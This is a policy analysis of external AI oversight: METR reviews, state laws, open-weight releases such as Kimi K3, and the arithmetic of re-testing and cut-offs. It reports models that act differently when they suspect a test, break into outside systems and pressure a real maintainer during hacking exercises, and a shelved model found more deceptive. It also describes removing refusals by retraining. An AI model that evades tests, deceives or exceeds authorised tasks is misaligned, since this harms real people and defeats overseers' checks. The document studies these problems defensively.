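Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published text and concluded that Anthropic had met the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR may have had little influence on the timing.

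In principle, someone with the power to act could see the full evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. The IMF's directors have this kind of access because they read staff reports before the public does. A government that dislikes a phrase, as Argentina's did in 2018, can delay publication without keeping the phrase from the Board.

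### Why developers and models are hard to test

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies. Financial auditors check standard claims by agreed methods, and AI has neither. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra does not oppose outside reviews, but wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can develop standards. By this argument, METR's reviews are closer to research than to an audit, and a rule that only requires "an audit" does not specify what the auditor should check.

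Even with agreed methods, the developer would hold the records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases where Claude had reached the real internet, and found three incidents where it had broken into outside systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

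METR's request led Anthropic to find transcripts it had overlooked, so a review can be useful even before the reviewer reads anything. But METR could not have found those transcripts without Anthropic's help, and it acknowledged in 2025 that its review method would not work against a developer that tried to game it.

The model's behaviour can also disrupt the test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

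AISI later replayed the scenario with several models and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate. That could mean the model would attack a real person, or that it didn't believe the testers.

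Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60 of 100 trials, testers will see about four cases of misbehaviour. If a later model has the same habits but suspects a test in 90 of 100 trials, they will see about one. They would report that misbehaviour had fallen by three-quarters, even though both models would treat real people the same way. Testers can discount only the trials in which a model voices its suspicion. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations in its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

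A model that detects a test can behave well during the test and differently afterward. Colombia's government also knew that the IMF was assessing it, but it couldn't run a sound budget just for the mission's visit to Bogotá.

Timing is another difficulty, because developers use their strongest models internally before anyone outside has access, and some are never released. On 15 July Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which only its own staff could use. If such a model helps to write code or design its successor, it can do damage long before release. The government's 30-day review under the June executive order comes just before release, as did METR's check of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has its own review process before a model goes into internal use, and an outside reviewer would be most useful at that stage.

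### Rules that would make reviews regular

METR's visits depend on invitations. Four sets of rules, three of them laws, would make some kind of outside scrutiny routine.

On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would check against.

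The state laws are binding. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares New York's law with California's and Illinois's, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits in Illinois.

| Rule | Starts | Duties of large developers | Regular outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
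| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Set up a safety team, meet minimum standards once they exist | Yes, but voluntary |

None of the four lets a reviewer stop a training run or a release. An auditor in Illinois will be able to report that a company isn't following its own safety framework, but the company can keep training while the state decides what to do. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

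The US government can stop access, as it did with Anthropic in June, but the officials who did so had no scheduled review to rely on. Outside reviewers examine developers but can't stop them, and the government doesn't examine them regularly. The IMF both reviews its borrowers and can suspend their lending.

Even weak rules may bring out information. As in Senegal, the truth may have to come from insiders, and California's whistleblower law gives employees of AI companies some protection. A critical audit could also influence insurers, investors or the next letter from the Commerce Department.

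### GPT-6.1 Astra, a test the developer failed by itself

In September 2026, OpenAI's own safety tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had learned that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

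A developer's judgement against its own product is more believable than one in its favour, because it costs the company sales. Such a judgement also shows that internal tests can find serious faults, even if models sometimes recognise the tests. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and could have changed either. Nobody outside the company knows how many earlier models came close to failing and were released anyway. The company's own staff can also keep using a model after its release is shelved, and they may be its heaviest users.

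The delay was short. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and wrote that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. A company under heavier pressure from investors or rivals might not be willing to wait even a few weeks, and under current rules no outside reviewer could make it wait.

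## Downloadable model weights: access that cannot be withdrawn

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because nobody outside the company had a copy. A developer that publishes its model weights permanently gives up that option. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, has published the weights of two models since July 2026, first Kimi K3 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring downloadable model.

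### What Moonshot gave away

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. It met that date, and developers could then download the model, retrain it for their own purposes and run it (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), so it takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

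Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold K3. The November rule on remote access applies only from roughly 760 chips of that class, so controls that slow the training of a new model hardly affect someone running a finished one. Users without chips can pay a hosting company to run K3 for them. The host can close an account, as Anthropic can with Claude, but the customer can then use the same model through another host.

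Moonshot keeps some legal control over K3. Its release statement, published in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, lets anyone use K3 for internal research or build it into products, and refers other uses to the licence. Companies with a reputation to lose will probably respect that licence, but criminals won't, and Moonshot can't stop a copy from running.

The IMF always keeps more control over its loans than Moonshot has over weights that people have already downloaded. It can withhold later instalments, and borrowers must still repay what they have drawn, sometimes ahead of schedule. A cloud company that hosts another company's weights can switch off its service, but Moonshot can only withhold the next version of its model.

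*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British testing institute AISI, notes that after releasing a model's weights a developer also can no longer monitor users, ban them or improve the safeguards when somebody finds a weakness. Moonshot could publish a repaired K3, but the people it most wanted to stop would keep the old version.

### How far open models trail closed ones

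*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model on a combined index of benchmarks to when the open model's weights came out. K3 was 95 days behind at release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

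A quoted gap therefore depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The method also leaves out models that developers keep private, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a finding by Lee and Barry from the research group Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Lee and Barry's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

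In July AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short hacking tasks it did about as well as a closed model four months older. On a simulated company network, which a model has to break into step by step, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI's next result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dates from 8 December and covers three newer, better-defended networks. K3.1 Pro is the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which came out in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

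The table adds two earlier averages from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
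| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking (Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5) | About 5 months between the two releases |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. In July, AISI thought the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. In December, it thought the gap had stayed about the same since July.

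### How long a suspension can deny an ability

Suspending a closed model keeps an ability from people only until they can get it elsewhere. The US government's order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro scores above Fable 5, so by 4 November at the latest anyone could download a model as good overall. Even if the government had never lifted its order, it would have denied people that level of general ability for at most 145 days.

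The period can be much shorter for a particular ability. If Anthropic's own tests are right, it was zero for finding the flaws at the centre of the June dispute, because the older Kimi K2.7 found them too.

Uren (2026) pointed out in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models were closing the gap with closed ones. People who conclude that restricting closed models is therefore pointless undervalue a delay of a few months. Project Glasswing's partners used such a delay to find thousands of serious flaws, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders.

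But defenders gain from the delay only if fixes reach users in time. In October Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Those attacks were useful in the time between writing a fix and delivering it.

### Why people want open weights

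AISI warns about open weights but also thinks they have real benefits. An organisation can run the model on its own machines, without sending data to the developer, and adapt it to a particular job. The developer can't change or retire a model that customers have already built on. Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of AISI's own.

Anyone with enough chips can repeat a test of K3, so outsiders can also check each other's results, which they couldn't do with METR's November analysis of Anthropic.

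Open models also compete on price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers benefit from these lower prices too, though V4-Pro did worse on that test.

Downloaded weights also make users independent of whoever controls access. The June order cut off Anthropic's customers in Britain and Japan within hours, over a dispute in which they had no part. A bank running its own copy of an open model would have kept working. Countries that don't want to depend on the IMF hold large reserves, although this costs far more than a credit line. A copy of the weights gives a company much the same independence from an American AI provider.

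It is still unclear how much harm open weights do in practice. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that an accidental release of the Mythos weights in April would have sped up existing risks without creating a new kind of danger. As evidence, he noted that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and little had changed more than a month later. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in late October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert says his argument largely stands, "but I'm nervous about it".

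A month without known attacks is weak evidence, because planning an attack takes time and victims may not notice it. GLM-5.3 was also still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. A stronger test of Lambert's view began in November, when K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

### The White House exemption

In early August 2026, three people familiar with the unpublished US framework for vetting models told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

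The officials' reasons are not public, but there is a decent case for the exemption. Open models were weaker than closed ones. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The administration also worried that heavy rules would make the US lose its technological lead over China. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai can ignore a voluntary American review, so including open models would mostly have delayed American developers, and users would have turned to the Chinese models.

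The case against downloadable weights starts with the weakness of open models' own safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The plan exempts open models from review, even though mistakes with them last longest. If reviewers miss something in a closed model, the government can still have it switched off, as it did in June. Review before release is the last chance to stop an open model, because the government can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

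The argument from weakness is also less convincing now. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, the model scored as high on Raschka's index as Fable 5, which the government had in June barred foreigners from using. That index measures general ability, so the score doesn't show that Ergo can hack as well as Fable 5. Finding out would take a review, but the plan described in August wouldn't have called for one. The framework remained secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it still included the exemption.

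A threshold based on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer releases it, would make more sense. The June executive order already calls for a benchmark of hacking ability, and most open models would probably fall below the threshold. The threshold would still not cover Chinese developers unless they volunteered.

### What a single test would have to cover

Access to downloaded weights cannot be withdrawn, so a gatekeeper can only apply a qualification test before release. This test is harder than the IMF's because it has to cover what anyone could do with the model for as long as copies exist, whereas IMF staff assess whether a government is likely to behave well for a year or two.

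Refusals should count for almost nothing when testers assess a model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Anyone with the weights can often remove refusals altogether by retraining the model, so testers should do that before measuring what it can do.

Retraining can also add abilities, as Kimi K3 shows. On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, the American and British testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Given these scores, an official with the power to block the release could reasonably have allowed it.

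Three months later Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, the model AISI found comparable to Mythos 5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Few others have Moonshot's skills and chips, but since 27 July any well-funded group could have started from the same weights. A pass mark for open models therefore needs a margin for the capability that others will add after release.

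Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that retraining has nothing to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models whose safeguards were added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

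Moonshot tried something similar with K3.1 Pro, removing security-related data from the later stages of training but not from K3's original training (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives results on Moonshot's own benchmark, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws. Within three attempts, a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0 percent, so the released version failed twice as often but still solved most of the tasks.

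The two results may differ partly because growing a pathogen requires particular facts, which a filter can remove. Moonshot traced part of the hacking ability to security material mixed into its general training data, but much of the rest probably comes from skill at coding, which no developer would want to remove. Moonshot's figures also describe only the model as released. A proper test would measure it again after retraining it on the missing security data.

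Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's December result fits that claim. The principle is sensible because it leaves defenders some time, but Moonshot decides for itself whether it has complied.

Moonshot hosted each model for 11 days before it published the weights. Outsiders had only those days to try the model while Moonshot could still decide against publishing. The preliminary assessment of K3 took seven of the 11 days, and AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came 34 days after the weights were published. Hosting K3.1 Pro for 90 days would have left time to test it fully and see how people were misusing it. Its weights would then have come out 143 days behind the closed frontier instead of 64, and a rival might have published a better open model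 first.

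## How often to re-test, and what a cut-off still prevents: a worked calculation

Unlike Moonshot, a gatekeeper that keeps control of a model or its chips can test again later, and must decide how often. The calculations below give rough answers. Their inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published how often AI customers start to misbehave or how quickly gatekeepers notice.

### Two ways a pass goes out of date

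A pass can become outdated because its holder changes. Colombia met the IMF's standard in April 2024, but by September 2025 its budget had worsened so much that it no longer did. A company with access to a restricted AI model can change too, for example if it gets a new owner or hires a dishonest employee.

A pass can also go out of date because the thing it covers becomes more powerful. The IMF doesn't have this problem, since a dollar from Colombia's credit line would have bought about as much in 2025 as in 2024. The same chips or AI model can do far more after a year, even if the customer hasn't changed.

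Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, give an idea of the speed. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games. A model scores 100 percent if it finishes every level in no more moves than a typical person needs.

The first two scores below come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the third from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the last two from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). All were measured with the standard setup, which gives every model the same simple software.

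| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| By early December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Much of this rise came from new models, which a gatekeeper could test as they appeared, but scores also rose for models already released. In July OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues reached 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by having the models write each game's rules as a program and check it against what happened. Developers can study the public games in advance, so that score isn't comparable with those in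 the table. Still, a customer already approved for one of these models could have gained the extra ability without asking anyone.

Fixed hardware can also do more over time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described in December a system that scored 75.56 percent on a competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. In March the best models had scored about half a percent on whatever hardware their developers chose. The card ran a model that someone else had trained on far more chips, so this is evidence about the computing power needed to run models, not to train them.

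The best evidence for training is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found a speed-up that growth in compute did not explain. Bot Mutiny gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses of the same data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the error its newly trained models make in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. But the commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of research at once, which would make part of the jump a one-off.

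Suppose an examiner lets a developer use a fixed amount of training compute and leaves a safety margin equal to twelve months of progress at the old pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the margin lasts 12 ÷ 1.9 = 6.3 months. It lasts 8.6 months at 1.4 times the old pace and 4.1 months at 2.9 times. An examiner that copied the IMF's twelve-month rule would probably have no margin left for the last few months of each year.

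When a model or chip becomes more useful, every holder's pass goes out of date at the same time. One new test of the model can then cover all its customers, but a change in a customer requires a test of that customer.

The gatekeeper could also schedule tests by progress instead of time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error that Cotra and Denain studied. A developer would stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but points out that this one doesn't capture anything a model learns in later training. Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro largely through later training, so a limit based on pretraining loss alone would probably have missed the change.

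Tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted to it, so the benchmark can't measure further improvement in that setup. A successor to the benchmark is due in early 2027. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

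### How long an unfit holder keeps access

Engineers have a similar problem with safety equipment that can fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection. Their mathematics also works for customers.

Suppose a gatekeeper runs a perfect test every T months, and holders who pass lose their fitness at a constant rate of λ (lambda) a month. At λ = 0.05, about 5 percent of the fit holders become unfit each month. The chance that a holder is still fit t months after passing is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Averaged over the T months until the next test, the chance of being fit is (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). The remainder is the share of the time in which an unfit holder keeps access:

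1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

For quarterly tests at λ = 0.05, λT is 0.15 and e^(−0.15) is 0.8607. The holder is fit for (1 − 0.8607) ÷ 0.15 = 92.9 percent of the quarter on average, and unfit for the other 7.1 percent.

| Time between tests | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 24.8% | 41.8% |
| Three months | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| One month | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The unfit share depends only on λ multiplied by T, so a gatekeeper whose customers become unfit twice as fast can keep the share the same by testing twice as often. For short intervals the share is roughly λT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves it.

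Both rates are far too high for the IMF's strongest borrowers. Mexico has held a Flexible Credit Line for 17 years and Colombia held one for 16, and between them they lost the status once in about 400 months. That suggests a λ of about 0.0025, at which a country tested yearly would be unfit but still have access only 1.5 percent of the time. One loss is little data, but yearly tests would still be reasonable even if the true rate were five times higher. A security-testing firm with access to a hacking model may well change faster than a country does, since it can be sold quickly.

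A gatekeeper such as Anthropic or OpenAI could estimate λ from its own records of approved customers. If 100 customers pass a perfect test in January and 14 of them fail it in April, then e^(−3λ) = 0.86 and λ is about 0.05 a month. The estimate is rough because the April test doesn't show when a customer went bad. *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) deals with a harder case, in which an inspector learns only that something has failed since the last visit, not how many times.

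The formula assumes that a holder who barely passed is no more likely to fail next month than one who passed easily, which is convenient but wrong for most borrowers. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) found that the best interval between inspections of machines whose parts wear down was long when the parts were new and very short when all of them were close to failing. A review after six months would have made more sense for Colombia, which missed a threshold in 2024, than for a country that passed easily.

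### Tests that miss

Suppose each test misses 40 percent of unfit holders. An unfit holder then has a 40 percent chance of passing one test, a 16 percent chance of passing two, a 6.4 percent chance of passing three, and so on. These chances add up to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, so an unfit holder keeps access for an average of two-thirds of an extra testing period. With quarterly tests, that is two months on top of the month and a half that even a perfect test would allow.

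At λ = 0.05, a fit holder stays fit for 20 months on average. With a flawed quarterly test, it then keeps access for about 3.5 months while unfit, or 15 percent of its total time with access. A perfect quarterly test reduces that share to 7.1 percent, but running the flawed test monthly reduces it further, to 5.5 percent.

This holds only if a holder who slips past one test might fail the next. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) covers quick tests that can detect only a fixed share of the possible faults, however often engineers repeat them. Senegal's false accounts were like the faults those tests miss, because every IMF review used the same figures. An AI model that can tell whenever it is being tested would be similar.

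Suppose a quarterly test always catches 60 percent of failures, and the other 40 percent stay hidden for five years, about as long as Senegal's did. The average failure then leads to 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 60 = 24.9 months of unfit access. Switching to monthly tests would cut this only to 24.3 months. Adding a thorough annual examination that also found the hidden failures would cut it to 3.3 months, so a gatekeeper in this position should spend its money on a test that finds hidden failures rather than on more frequent tests of the same kind.

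### What frequent tests cost

Running a benchmark is cheap by industry standards. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to run GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, so monthly runs would cost around $313,000 a year for one model.

Assessing a company closely takes much longer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 2.5 full-time staff eleven weeks. If METR did the same for six developers every quarter, its 24 assessments a year would take about 660 person-weeks, or roughly 14 full-time staff. A government could easily afford that, though it might have trouble finding the people.

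If the gatekeeper waits eleven weeks for the report before acting, a developer that becomes unfit just after the reviewers have collected their evidence gets an extra two and a half months. That is more than the two months it gains, on average, from a quarterly test that misses 40 percent of failures. A short monthly check of a few items may therefore be more useful than a longer quarterly study, as long as the monthly check covers the right ones.

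Testing more often also produces more wrongful cut-offs. Suppose a gatekeeper has 1,000 customers, all fit at the start, that λ is 0.05, and that each test misses 40 percent of unfit customers and wrongly fails 2 percent of fit ones.

| Time between tests | Unfit customers caught at the first test | Fit customers cut off at the first test | Chance that a customer who stays fit fails at least one test in a year |
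|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 271 | 11 | 2% |
| Three months | 84 | 17 | 8% |
| One month | 29 | 19 | 22% |

With monthly tests, two in five of the customers cut off at the first test are actually fit. The proportion is higher if customers rarely become unfit. At the Flexible Credit Line's rate of 0.0025, the first quarterly test would catch about four unfit customers and wrongly cut off 20 fit ones.

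The gatekeeper can add these costs together to choose how often to test. Suppose a test costs $2,000, a wrongful cut-off costs the customer $50,000, and an unfit customer does $15,000 of damage a month. Because 2 percent of tests of fit customers end in a wrongful cut-off, the expected cost of each test is about $3,000. Testing every T months then costs $3,000/T a month, and unfit access costs about $15,000 × 0.05 × T/2, or $375T, a month. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, at about 2.8 months.

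If customers go bad only at the Flexible Credit Line's rate, the best interval grows to almost 13 months. The closeness to the IMF's twelve-month rule is a coincidence, because the dollar figures are invented. The square root in the formula does not depend on those figures, and it reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If a gatekeeper underestimates the damage by a factor of four, for example, it will test half as often as it should.

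The damage figure is the weak part of this calculation. A customer using a hacking model to shut down a power grid could cause billions of dollars in damage in a day, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is. For such models, the calculation mostly supports testing as often as staff can manage and using the remaining effort to shorten wrongful cut-offs. A customer that can prove it was wrongly cut off and regain access within two days loses far less than $50,000.

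### Whether a cut-off lands in time

Tests decide who keeps access. A gatekeeper that catches somebody misusing chips also needs to stop the work before it is finished.

Suppose a customer begins a forbidden training run that takes L months. The gatekeeper notices at a constant rate of μ (mu) a month and then needs d months to act. It must notice within the first L − d months, or the run will finish before the cut-off. The chance of that is:

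1 − e^(−μ(L − d))

If the delay is as long as the run, the chance is zero. gw gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. The results for a three-month run are as follows.

| Average time to notice | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months (μ = 0.25) | 53% | 39% | 22% |
| Two months (μ = 0.5) | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| One month (μ = 1) | 95% | 86% | 63% |

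A cut-off that comes before the run ends can still come late in it. At μ = 0.5, the gatekeeper prevents 48 percent of the run's computing on average with no delay, but only 25 percent with a month's delay. Both figures depend on the customer being unable to take its latest checkpoint to another supplier.

The two-month average is short compared with the record. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list about 19 months after certifying it. At that speed, μ is about 0.05, and the chance of stopping a three-month run is 15 percent even if the gatekeeper acts at once. Cloud companies should do better, since they can see heavy use as it happens.

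Better training methods reduce the chance of a timely cut-off further. If they halved the time needed to build the same model on the same chips, L would fall from 3 months to 1.5. At μ = 0.5, that chance would fall from 78 to 53 percent with no delay, and from 63 to 22 percent with a month's delay. So a month-long procedure may be tolerable today but nearly useless in a year.

A customer that passes a scheduled quarterly test and starts a three-month run the next day can finish just before the next test. If the gatekeeper instead tests on random days, once every three months on average, a perfect test has a 63 percent chance of interrupting that run. The IMF publishes its review dates because governments need to plan, but a cloud company has little reason to publish its test dates.

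Investigating alarms before acting on them also makes cut-offs more accurate. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 customers are running forbidden projects, and its alarms go off for 2 percent of honest customers each month. Over three months, acting on every alarm at once would stop about 8 of the 10 forbidden runs and interrupt about 58 honest customers. Investigating each alarm for a month first would stop about 6 and could spare most of the honest customers. Those interrupted by mistake lose time but not work, because they can restart from a checkpoint. For ordinary models, the month of investigation is probably worthwhile, but for a model that could help build a weapon, letting two more forbidden runs finish would be far worse than interrupting 58 honest customers.

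The company could also halve the customer's computing time while it investigates. The run would then advance by only two weeks during that month, which raises the chance of stopping it in time from 63 to 71 percent. An honest customer would lose two weeks of computing time.

For weights that somebody has already downloaded, L is zero, and so is the chance of a timely cut-off.
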